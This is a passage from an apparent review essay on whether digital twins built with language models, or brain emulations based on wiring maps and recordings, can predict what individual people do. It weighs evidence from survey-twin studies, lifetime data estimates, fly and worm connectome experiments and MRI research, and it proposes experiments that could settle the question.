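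Suppose researchers have recruited only 90% of their planned sample and want to use the twins to make up for the missing 10%. The twins then have to reduce variance by more than 10%, which requires a residual correlation above the square root of 0.10, about 0.32. The correlation was well below that in all 12 experiments. In a simulation that drew 90% of the participants at random, 500 times for each experiment, the twins never made up for the missing 10% at the studies' actual sample sizes.

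Each of these experiments uses one or a few answers per person. Such answers are noisy, so low correlations don't prove that the twins capture nothing about the individuals. A twin might predict someone's average over fifty gambles much better than it predicts a single choice. But everyday behaviour also consists largely of single choices, and the twins predicted single choices little better than the group average did.

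### Whether a twin's answers mean what a person's do

Psychologists treat a questionnaire answer as a sign of an underlying trait, such as extraversion, and check whether the answers are related to one another as expected. Zhang and Ma applied these checks to digital twins built with four newer models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The twins often grouped personality questions roughly as people do, with the questions on extraversion clustering together. But none passed a stricter test called metric invariance, which requires each question to reflect its underlying trait as strongly in one group as in the other. In the main personality comparison, more than half of the questions failed, often because the twins' answers followed the trait too closely. A real extravert may still hate parties, but a twin told that she is an extravert is more likely to answer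 every related question accordingly. Equal scores from a person and a twin therefore don't necessarily indicate equal extraversion. Park's group found the same excessive consistency across survey opinions.

The twins' answers also tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. When Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to match the human distribution, the correlations across people fell. A researcher can therefore bring the spread ratio close to 1 without adding any information about individuals, and can even lose some.

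Another test used surveys that had followed Americans through the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the twins the date and the recent news made almost no difference to the accuracy of their predictions, though it should have improved them if twins respond to events as people do. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the prompt said about dates and events, although the models usually recognised the dates and events they received. A simulation at the lifelong level would have to do much better, since its answers must change when the person's circumstances change.

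Zhang and Ma also compared free writing in English and Chinese, which is nearer to the everyday level. Digital twins with rich personal data came closer to the psychological content of what people wrote, but still differed in language and in what was particular to each writer.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced. The available comparisons suggest that newer models are better at reproducing groups but have improved much less at reproducing individuals.

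Peng and colleagues reran their 19 studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. The best results, a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) set to zero. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further to fill in Twin-2K-500 questionnaires with all the answers hidden. This brought no significant improvement, and the model became worse at following instructions. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

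The Nanjing study found a sharper difference between reproducing human biases and simulating individuals accurately. Its twins scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the 17 tasks, with an older model, DeepSeek V3-0324, scoring highest. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash was slightly less accurate but reproduced 11 of 16 known effects on human judgement, while the older model reproduced seven.

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a survey of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans. The original study had found that each party overestimates how much the other dislikes and dehumanises it, by 24 to 38 points depending on the measure. Since party membership bears directly on these questions, they should suit a digital twin. Wang's group had an earlier and a later model from three families predict the respondents' ratings:

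| Model | Average error in the gap between parties, in points | Average residual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 |

The later model had a smaller group error in every family. GPT's group error fell by almost half, but its residual correlation rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Qwen's residual correlation fell slightly, while Llama's rose a great deal from almost zero. The paired models differ in design and training as well as age, so the table can't show what caused the changes. It does show that a large gain in accuracy at the group level can come with almost no gain in telling people apart.

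Group-level performance isn't yet good either. Pew's 12-point error came from Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than GPT-4.1 at most tasks. Pew also ran its January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each model came within five points of the human result. The lists differ, so a user can't pick the better model without knowing which questions it will get right.

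Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the mega-study with a model released since the middle of 2026. The closest substitute is Park's rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, which used different people and easier questions and showed only a modest improvement over GPT-4o. Rerunning the mega-study would be fairly simple, because the Columbia group has put its data and code online. But a later model may therefore have been trained on the participants' answers, so a sudden jump in its score would need checking against unpublished questions.

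## How much data about one person would be enough

More than 500 answers told the twins in the Columbia mega-study little about how each person differed from the rest. An obvious response is to collect more, and a rough calculation shows how much behaviour there is to collect. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information in human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives for 80 years would produce

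10 bits/s × 57,600 s/day × 365 days/year × 80 years ≈ 1.7 × 10^10 bits

or about 2 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

The rate of 10 bits a second comes from tasks such as typing. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister list rates from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. At the rate for speech, someone who talked all day for 80 years would produce about 8 gigabytes. But most of life involves much lower rates than these tasks, so the estimate of 2 gigabytes may well be too high.

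The figure leaves out anything that makes no difference to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. That is reasonable for measuring typing, but a man may be able to tell from how his wife types that she is angry. A simulation with a voice or a body would have to reproduce such details. Zheng and Meister also leave out activities such as dancing, for which they think a rate would be hard to define.

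It also leaves out the situations that people respond to. A record that a woman said "no" is useless without the question she was answering. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, so a full record of what her senses took in over the same 80 years would fill about 200 million gigabytes. She would use only a tiny part of it, but nobody recording her life could know in advance which part.

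Even if the total is small, a small sample of it may not be enough, because that depends on how well one part of a person's behaviour predicts the rest. Two gigabytes of one repeated paragraph are predictable after a page, whereas two gigabytes of coin tosses remain unpredictable however many someone has seen. A person's behaviour lies somewhere between these extremes.

### Picking out a person and predicting her

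One interpretation of these numbers is that a small sample would be enough. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so 33 yes-or-no questions could single out any one of them if each answer halved the number of remaining candidates (2^33 is about 8.6 billion). If a model could already predict how every kind of person behaves, it would need only enough data to identify which kind someone is, and a two-hour interview should easily provide that.

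A passport number singles out one person but predicts almost nothing she will do. The 500 answers in Twin-2K-500 are probably far more than enough to identify each participant, yet the twins built from them predict individual differences poorly. The data have to bear on the behaviour in question, and the model has to be able to use them to predict it.

The opposite reading is based on rare events. Suppose there are 200 kinds of serious but unusual situation, such as finding out that a brother has been stealing from the family firm, and each happens to a person once in 40 years on average. That person would face about five such situations a year. A two-year record would contain about ten, and about 95% of the situations in the third year would be of kinds not in the record. Ten years of recording would still miss more than three-quarters of the kinds. These numbers are invented, but the pattern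 holds whenever many different things each happen rarely.

A model could learn from other people how such situations usually go, but it would still need signs in her ordinary behaviour of whether she would confront her brother or keep quiet. A moderate record may be enough if those signs exist, but if they don't, a longer record of ordinary days won't help much.

### Adding data to a digital twin

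Researchers can test how much data is enough by giving a model more and more data about the same people. If accuracy stops rising, the model may have enough data, the extra data may contain nothing useful, or the model may be failing to use it. Accuracy close to the person's own test-retest consistency suggests that the data is sufficient. If accuracy is well below that, researchers can try another method on the same data. If that method does better, the first model failed to use some of the useful information in the data.

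When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, survey accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The full interview had raised accuracy nine points above what demographic facts alone achieved, so a fifth of it provided about three-quarters of the gain. But even with the full interview, the simulations fell well short of the participants' own consistency, and adding other survey answers helped. The model therefore lacked useful information, and more interviewing of the same kind might not have provided it.

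The most likely reason for the small loss is that people repeat themselves. A woman who goes to church every Sunday may mention it when she talks about her childhood, her marriage and her week. A random fifth of the transcript probably still touches on most of her life, but an interview that stopped after 24 minutes might not get past her schooldays. So the test shows that much of a long interview is redundant for this survey, but not that a short interview would be enough.

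In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full record of about 128,000 characters with a summary of about 13,000. For example, the summary gave a person's percentile on five personality traits instead of 44 questions and answers. The twins did about as well with the summaries. But the researchers needed all 44 answers to work out the percentiles, so they tested shortening the record, not collecting less data. The result suggests that the details of single answers added little to the twins' overall scores.

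The comparison with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, helps to explain why. Even after training on 650 other participants, trees given the full record were only marginally more accurate than trees given demographic facts alone. Two quite different methods gained little accuracy from the record, which suggests that the data were mostly uninformative about these questions. This isn't proof, because 650 people may be too few to reveal which of 500 answers matter. The trees became more accurate than the twins after training on about 75 people, but that doesn't show that the twins made no use of their data, since the trees were also trained on other people's answers to the same question.

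### Nearly eight hundred answers from a German panel

The clearest gains from more data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. For *Synthetic Personalities*, Leonard Kinzinger and Jochen Hartmann of the Technical University of Munich used the 2023 answers of 500 participants. They held back 183 questions and gave three fairly small language models 38 demographic facts about each participant, followed by up to 728 other answers in four equal batches.

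They ranked the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread, using normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) ÷ log₂ k

Here k is the number of possible answers and p(i) is the share of people who give answer i. A question that everyone answers the same way scores 0, and one whose answers are evenly spread scores 1. The highest-scoring questions were added first.

The models received the data either as a written summary or as the original questions and answers, and answered with or without reasoning first. Averaging the published scores over all 12 combinations of model and method gives:

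| Data about the person | Accuracy | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic facts | 0.687 | 0.289 |
| with 182 more answers | 0.686 | 0.335 |
| with 364 more answers | 0.712 | 0.421 |
| with 546 more answers | 0.728 | 0.501 |
| with 728 more answers | 0.739 | 0.507 |

In one of these combinations, Kinzinger and Hartmann also removed all the personal data, and accuracy fell to about 0.65, from 0.76 with everything included. That difference of nearly 11 points is much larger than the 1.4-point gain in the mega-study. Personal data helped most on questions where the usual answer was wrong for the person. Going from demographic facts to the full record added 8.6 points on the third of questions that the model found hardest without personal data, and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

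The correlation almost stopped rising after 546 answers. The order of the questions is probably not the main reason. The last batch contained the questions on which people differed least, which might have made it the least useful, but adding the questions in random order produced curves that the researchers couldn't distinguish statistically from the ranked ones.

Some of the flattening seems to come from the models. Given the full record as questions and answers, the version of Qwen 3 that reasoned before answering reached a correlation of 0.590, against 0.504 for the version that answered directly. Both had the same data, so the version that answered directly must have left some of the information unused. Adding the last batch of data made the reasoning version of Gemma 4 worse at telling people apart, lowering its correlation from 0.542 to 0.502, although its accuracy rose.

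Kinzinger and Hartmann think the panel's answers reveal more about individuals than those in Twin-2K-500, which is plausible, but the answers they held back were also easier to infer. About two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values and personality. Facts about someone's circumstances constrain one another. If a man rents a small flat and draws a pension, a model can infer a good deal about his household and income without being able to predict how he would act in a quarrel. The study is good evidence that several hundred facts about a person help a model infer others, but weaker evidence about how much data a model needs to predict what someone will do.

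### Longer samples of a person's writing

Writing is closer to everyday behaviour than survey answers are. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Francesco Di Cursi and colleagues gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked each model to answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. They compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the person's own. The models were GPT-4 and three much smaller ones, all several generations old.

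The posts often made little difference. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.58 without the posts and 0.50 with them, but Llama 3.1 and Gemma did better than either without the posts, with errors of 0.47. The people in the sample were mostly very open, so a model that gave open-minded answers by default would be right about most of them. With the posts, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter and about 1.1 for the least open.

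Di Cursi and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving GPT-4 increasing amounts of each of the six longest texts. As the text grew, the error fell for some traits and people, stayed flat for others, and sometimes rose for neuroticism. When the researchers gave one long text to all four models in the same way, the smaller models' errors rose and fell irregularly, and Gemma stopped producing valid answers beyond about 3,500 words.

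In another experiment that helps explain this, they gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, so the prompt contained exactly what the answers should reflect. Most of the models still failed to reproduce high and low scores reliably, so the posts alone can't explain why those models failed to improve with more posts. GPT-4 did much better on extraversion and neuroticism, so where it failed to improve with more posts on those traits, the posts probably contained too little evidence, or evidence that was too hard to find.

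Six texts and four old models are a weak basis for conclusions about current systems, which handle long documents far better. The uneven errors on openness may be a more lasting result. A model needs little data about a typical person because its default answers are already close, but it needs enough data about an unusual person to override those defaults. A single figure for "enough data" would therefore be too high for some people and much too low for others.

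None of these experiments used anything close to the record of a whole life. An interview of 6,500 words amounts to about 33,000 bits by the method used for the typist, or one part in 500,000 of the lifetime total. Comparing a fifth of an interview with the whole of it gives very little evidence about what would happen with a thousand interviews' worth of talk, recorded over years while the person was doing other things.

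### Counting samples of brain activity

Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. Even a small brain recording might therefore contain a great deal that never shows in what someone does, which gives supporters of brain data a reason to expect more from an hour of recording than from an hour of observed behaviour. Mitelut, whose neural emulators would learn from such recordings, argues that laboratories could collect as much data from rodents as developers use to train language models.

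Mitelut counts each measurement of each brain parcel as one token, the unit of text (a word or part of a word) that a language model processes. At 1,000 measurements a second, the numbers are:

| Recording | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One rodent, 32 parcels, 30 days | 32 × 1,000 × 86,400 × 30 | 8.3 × 10^10 |
| 15 rodents, 128 parcels each, two years | 15 × 128 × 1,000 × 86,400 × 730 | 1.2 × 10^14 |

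These agree with Mitelut's rounded figures of about 100 billion and 100 trillion, so the multiplication is right. The second figure matches the paper's estimate for GPT-4's training data, but the comparison is wrong because a measurement of brain activity usually contains much less new information than a token of text.

Electrical activity summed over a patch of brain can't change completely from one thousandth of a second to the next, so each measurement is largely predictable from the one before. When the correlation between measurements fades steadily with time, statisticians can estimate how many independent ones a recording is worth for calculating an average:

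independent measurements ≈ n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

Here n is the number of measurements and r is the correlation between neighbouring ones. If r were 0.99, a thousand measurements would be worth about five independent ones, and the 120 trillion in the table would shrink to about 600 billion. The actual r depends on the signal. Doubling the sampling rate would double Mitelut's count even if the animals did nothing new, though faster measurements do capture rapid changes that slower ones would miss. Neighbouring parcels also tend to be active together, which further reduces the number of independent measurements.

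Language-model tokens aren't independent either, because words depend on one another. But the text they come from covers millions of different subjects and events, while the recordings would come from 15 animals. For a simulation of one particular rodent, only a fifteenth of the data would be about that rodent. Brain data may reveal more about how an individual handles each situation, but a two-year recording includes only the situations the animal met in those two years, however often the equipment samples its brain.

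### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could settle much of this by recording consenting people for years and keeping the later years out of the model. Suppose 200 volunteers agreed to five years of recording. Researchers would collect their messages, conversations, purchases, movements and computer use, along with as much as possible of what they were responding to. The volunteers would also answer some questions repeatedly, to show how consistent their answers are.

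At the end of the third year, the researchers would build separate twins of each volunteer from the last week, month, year and three years of data. All the records would end on the same day, so each twin's newest data would be equally recent. As a check, one twin would get the record of another volunteer of similar age and background. If it did just as well, the volunteer's own data would be adding nothing beyond what a similar person's data could provide.

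In the last two years, each twin would receive the situation a volunteer faced and give a probability for each possible response before seeing the real one. Researchers could then measure the value of the personal data in bits:

gain = average of log₂( probability from the twin ÷ probability from the base model )

Each probability is the one assigned to what the person actually did. Suppose the base model gives a woman a 50% chance of declining an invitation and her twin gives 80%. The twin gains 0.68 bits if she declines and loses 1.32 if she accepts. The researchers would have to score choices separately from wording, since a twin could gain many bits just by learning her spelling habits.

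If the gain kept rising from one year of data to three, more recording would be worthwhile. If it levelled off near the volunteers' own consistency, the twins would have enough data. If it levelled off well below that, the researchers could give the same records to a newer model, and a jump in the score would show that the old model had missed something in them. They could also add brain recordings for some volunteers to see if these help where more behavioural data don't.

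Together, the volunteers' records would also include the rare situations that no single record contains. At the invented rate of five a year, 200 people would face about 2,000 such situations in the two held-out years. Researchers could then check whether three years of someone's ordinary behaviour improves predictions of what she does in a crisis, the point on which the two readings of the lifetime figure differ.

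The practical difficulties are serious. The volunteers' friends and families would appear in the records without having volunteered. People may behave differently when they know they are being recorded, and some volunteers would drop out, perhaps just when their lives became hardest to predict. The researchers would also have to keep the records out of the training data of any model they tested.

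A quicker version could start now with the German panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann used only its 2023 answers, but the survey has interviewed some of the same people many times over the years. Researchers could build twins from one, five or ten years of someone's earlier answers and test how well they predict the later ones. Those later answers already exist, so nobody would have to wait five years for a result. However, the panel's licence rules out using the leading commercial models, and yearly questionnaires miss nearly everything people say and do from day to day.

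## What a simulation must contain besides a record of behaviour

A longer record of someone's behaviour improves a simulation only if it helps to tell apart the possible reasons for what the person did. Suppose a program has this record of how a man responds when people ask him for a loan:

| Amount | Who asked | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | a close friend | lent it |
| £60 | a close friend | lent it |
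| £90 | a close friend | lent it |
| £300 | a colleague | refused |
| £500 | a neighbour | refused |

Suppose a record of a man's loans shows that he lent small sums to close friends and refused large sums to everyone else. He may be following an amount rule, lending less than £100 to anyone who asks and refusing larger requests. He may instead be following a friendship rule, lending to close friends and nobody else. Both rules fit the record, but if a close friend asks for £400, he will refuse under the amount rule and lend the money under the friendship rule. A thousand more entries wouldn't show which rule he follows if close friends only ever asked for small sums and everyone else for large ones. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

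Researchers could intervene to find out which of the two rules the man follows. If he had agreed to take part in such tests, they could have a colleague ask him for £20. He would lend it under the amount rule and refuse under the friendship rule.

A brain recording might also help, without any new request, if it showed how close he came to refusing each loan. Under the amount rule, he should have come closer at £90 than at £20, although he lent the money both times, while under the friendship rule the amount should have made no difference. Researchers would first need to know which signal to look at. They might get some of the same information from a more detailed record of behaviour that included how long he hesitated.

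A language model would fall back on what it has learned from other people. If most people stretch their limits for a close friend, it will predict that he lends the £400. That prediction will be wrong if he has a strict limit that he has never had reason to show.

Single neurons raise the same problem. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) gives a formal definition of what neuroscientists call degeneracy. A model neuron is degenerate if it has two very different sets of properties, θ and θ′, for which

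x(t; θ) ~ x(t; θ′)

Here x is the neuron's activity over time, and ~ means that the two activities count as equivalent, for example because they have the same rhythm. Two such neurons behave alike when undisturbed but can respond very differently to the same disturbance. So a simulation could match all of a brain's ordinary activity and still go wrong when something unusual happens. But degeneracy also helps anyone who only wants the right behaviour, because many different sets of properties produce it in ordinary situations.

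Different models can still fit the same brain recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that researchers also need to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes.

### Four ways to represent a person

The main candidates for a simulation differ in what they take from the person and what they leave to guesswork:

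| Representation | What the person's data fix | What they leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Text profile in a language model's prompt | the facts and answers in the text | everything on which people with the same profile differ |
| Language model fine-tuned on the person | responses in situations like the recorded ones | which of many parameter settings produces those responses |
| Model fitted to behaviour and coarse brain signals | behaviour and the measured signals | whatever the neurons do that the signals average out |
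| Model constrained by wiring | which neurons can signal to which through synapses | cell properties, exact connection strengths, other chemical signals and the brain's current state |

The great advantage of a text profile is that anyone can correct it. Adding one sentence, such as "he never lends more than £100", would probably settle the case.

Fine-tuning on the man's own responses could pick up habits that nobody would think to write down, such as how he softens a refusal. But a model with billions of parameters can fit a few thousand responses in many ways, and the training data don't determine which is right about the £400. The fine-tuned twins in earlier studies learned from many people's answers, so they don't show what training on one person's long record would achieve.

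Coarse brain signals add a constraint, but a flexible network could predict the signals with one set of its parts and the behaviour with another. The signals would then have no effect on the predictions of behaviour. Mitelut's neural emulators avoid this by calculating behaviour from the predicted state of the brain.

A model constrained by wiring goes further and copies part of the mechanism. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, compare two ways of forecasting the weather, one from the temperature and rain of previous days and the other from a detailed simulation of air currents. The two may often agree, but they expect the simulation to do better in conditions it wasn't adjusted for. That is plausible, but they work for the advocacy group Carboncopies and offer no test of it. It also requires the mechanism to be right.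 A simulation of air currents with badly wrong values could easily do worse than a forecast based on yesterday's temperature. The benefit of copying the mechanism therefore depends heavily on how many of a brain's unknown values the wiring can determine.

### Wiring and activity in the fly's visual system

The strongest evidence for including wiring in a simulation comes from the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated network of 45,669 neurons with about 1.5 million connections taken from maps of that region. The maps didn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a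 million. They found values for these without any recordings of neural activity, by training the network to detect motion in video clips, because real flies use this circuit for that task.

They trained 50 such networks, took the ten that performed the task best, and compared them with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. The median prediction of the ten networks was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, two well-known families of cells, detect motion.

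Predicting neural activity accurately required both the wiring and the training. Networks with the fly's wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted well whether a cell prefers brighter or dimmer light, but predicted poorly which direction of motion it prefers. Networks that were trained on the task but had only a summary of the connections between cell types predicted neural activity poorly.

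The study also contains a real example of the loan problem. In living flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. In some of the 50 networks it did the same, in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the rest, so the downward group's error was only about 0.4% higher than the upward group's. Keeping only the networks that matched the measured direction of T4c also corrected the model's account of two other cell types that feed into it, Mi4 and Mi9.

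*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work that supports the same conclusion. A wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to choose between them. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain soon, but if the result held at that scale, a wiring map and a modest recording might be enough to emulate one.

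Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits to test when wiring is most informative. They treated one network as the "brain", copied its wiring, and trained the copy on the same task. When neurons had only 10% of the possible connections, the activity of the copy's neurons correlated 0.85 with that of the originals. At 80%, the correlation was only 0.38. When the copy was also given rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Real brains have sparse connections, which favours the method.

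Good performance on a task is weak evidence that a network has the right wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the same fly network and a randomly wired one to detect moving edges. After five training steps, the fly network had the lower error (0.514 against 0.698), but both had started from values already tuned to the fly's wiring. When they started from the same untuned values, the difference in error vanished. Dhiman followed the training for at most ten steps, so longer training might still reveal an advantage. The experiment also didn't test whether the neurons behaved like a fly's, for which Lappalainen's group found detailed wiring essential.

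### Measured signals in the worm

The result for the roundworm is much less encouraging. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms so that light could activate one neuron at a time, and watched the other neurons in the head for a response. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. About 6% passed a strict test for a reliable signal from one neuron to the other.

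They compared these measurements with a simulation built from the worm's mapped synapses, which used gene activity to estimate whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons with stronger predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones, but the overall agreement was very poor. Predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many pairs joined by a synapse showed no reliable signal, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response.

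Wrong estimates of the connections' strengths were only part of the problem. Adjusting every strength and sign to fit the measurements, without adding connections, improved the agreement, but it stayed poor. The researchers then tested mutant worms that largely lack one way of releasing chemicals outside synapses. The wiring predicted these worms' signals somewhat better, which suggests that some of the signals it fails to predict in normal worms travel through the surrounding tissue. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often within seconds.

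The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. This is the strongest evidence here that a map of a brain's wiring leaves out information needed to build a simulation. Some of the disagreement may come from the simulation's own assumptions, and the engineered worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones. Randi and colleagues also point out that chemicals may spread less effectively through a mammal's much larger brain.

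The fly and worm results are compatible because the fly simulation had two advantages that the worm simulation lacked. The fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so a few hundred numbers can describe all of it, and researchers know what task it performs. Most of a human brain is probably more like the worm, since nobody can write down the task that a person's memories and loyalties perform. Emulation researchers could use the person's recorded behaviour as the task, and search for parameter values that make a network with her wiring act as she did. But then they would need a good behavioural record as well as a brain map.

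Other studies suggest that combining kinds of data works better than relying on one. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex from wiring data, measurements of single cells and synapses, and recordings of activity. Although they trained it only on brief responses to drifting stripes, it also worked for natural scenes. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared standard networks fitted to recordings with networks that also had some features of real cortex, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. It reports that some of these features improved predictions of how the circuit responds when researchers disturb it, both in simulated data and in mice.

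None of this work concerns individuals. Lappalainen's group used a standard wiring pattern repeated across the eye, and Randi's group averaged over many worms, although the responses of a given pair of neurons varied between worms and even between trials. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, suggest that differences in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may help explain why individuals with similar wiring behave differently. If so, even a perfect map of one person's neurons could miss part of what makes her different.

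### What brain scans reveal about individual people

Nobody has a wiring map of a whole human brain, so the evidence on people comes mostly from MRI scans. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three large collections of scans from about 50,000 participants in total. They measured the thickness of the brain's outer layer and how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together at rest, then correlated these features with measures such as mental ability and psychiatric symptoms.

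Among 3,928 children aged nine and ten, the median strength of the correlations was 0.01, and only 1% were stronger than 0.06. The largest that held up in a separate group of children was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between children. Brain-imaging studies typically have about 25 participants. At that size, chance can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two studies of the same question could easily reach opposite conclusions.

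Predictions that combine many brain features do better. The best one correlated 0.39 with scores for crystallised intelligence, which is roughly accumulated knowledge, in children whose data the researchers had not used to fit it. That accounts for about 15% of the differences in their scores. But scores on the full set of ability tests correlate about 0.90 with a retest, so testing a child would predict a later score far better than scanning the child's brain.

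Other researchers have disputed the need for thousands of participants. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, defend predictions that combine many features, and Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, recommend better study design as well as larger samples. Personality still seems difficult. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* urges caution about links between personality and brain connectivity, partly because repeated scans of the same person agree poorly, but does not conclude that there are none.

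This dispute is mainly about whether a finding replicates in new participants. A simulation also needs the finding to be informative about the individual, and a correlation of 0.1 is nearly useless for that, even if every laboratory can reproduce it.

The results are strong evidence that a short scan reveals little about how someone differs from other people, but they are less informative about many hours of recordings from one person. Marek and colleagues recommend following the same people over time and using interventions, because such designs often produce larger effects. For a simulation, the useful relation is between a person's current brain activity and what that person does next, and comparing thousands of people who were each scanned briefly is a poor way to find it.

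Larger models of brain activity don't yet supply that relation either. Banville, King and colleagues trained TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). It predicts how activity across the brain will change in response to video, sound or language, including for new material and for people not in the training data. They report that it is several times as accurate as older linear methods and reproduces several classic findings.

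TRIBE v2 predicts how a brain responds to a film, not what the person does after watching it. Its success with new people suggests it has learned much about responses most people share. If it predicts a woman's brain activity from the film alone, the prediction contains no information about her that wasn't already in the model or the film. The model could still be a starting point for simulating her if researchers adapted it to her scans and connected it to her later choices.

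### Findings that would favour each view

The most direct test would collect brain data and behavioural data for equal amounts of time, with each participant spending ten hours in a scanner and ten hours outside it, answering questions and making choices. Researchers would make two copies of the same language-model twin of each person, then add the scans to one and the extra answers and choices to the other. Both copies would also have access to anything the participant did in the scanner. Researchers would then compare how well the copies predicted new choices, including some designed to separate rules that fit the existing record equally well, like the colleague's request for £20.

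The behaviour-only view would be stronger if the extra answers and choices improved the predictions as much as the scans did, or if a few well-chosen questions settled most disagreements between twins that fit the same record. It would also be stronger if twins with very different inner workings made the same correct predictions in new situations, because the mechanism a simulation used would then matter little.

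The brain-data view would be better supported if scans improved predictions more than spending the same time on questions and choices, and if a person's own scans helped more than someone else's. The evidence would be stronger still if a brain measurement selected one of several twins that fit the person's behaviour equally well, as measurements of T4c neurons did among the fly networks, and that twin then predicted the person's later choices best.

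Researchers could run a similar test of wiring on flies. They would record how individual flies behave, map each fly's brain after death, and build two models of each fly, one with its own wiring and one with a different fly's. If the fly's own wiring predicted its habits better, that would be the first good reason to expect a map of a person's brain to capture what is particular to that person. If both models predicted equally well, mapping might still produce a good simulation of a typical fly, but the builders would have to get the individual differences elsewhere.

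## Whether a simulation would hold in new situations

Researchers can fit a simulation only to things a person has already done, however they represent her. The simulation also has to be right about situations missing from that record, and these can be new in several ways. Suppose researchers build a digital twin of a nurse from a long interview and 500 questionnaire answers. They might ask it whether she trusts the police, which is a new question of a familiar type, or have it bargain over the price of a car, which is a new task. They might have it make all her decisions for a week, with each choice depending on earlier ones. Or they might ask it about the nurse ten years later, after she has changed.

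Most scores for digital twins come from new questions of a familiar type. The Columbia twins showed a human bias in a famous scenario but not in a new one. The mouse-cortex model worked on unfamiliar images, but it predicts neural activity rather than behaviour.

Training on many kinds of human data seems to help with new questionnaires. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted other answers with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 datasets, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. The researchers kept four of the 29 datasets out of its prediction training, but these may not have been very new to the model. They were questionnaires about things like personality and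 career interests, and three of them also appear in the part of the project that measured psychological traits.

Chiron also simulated 15 experiments that it had not trained on. It got the direction of the effects right 90.5% of the time and missed their size by 0.224 standard deviations on average, while the general-purpose models missed by at least 1.254. The improvement is large, but it is in predicting the results of groups rather than what each person would do.

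### Centaur and 160 psychology experiments

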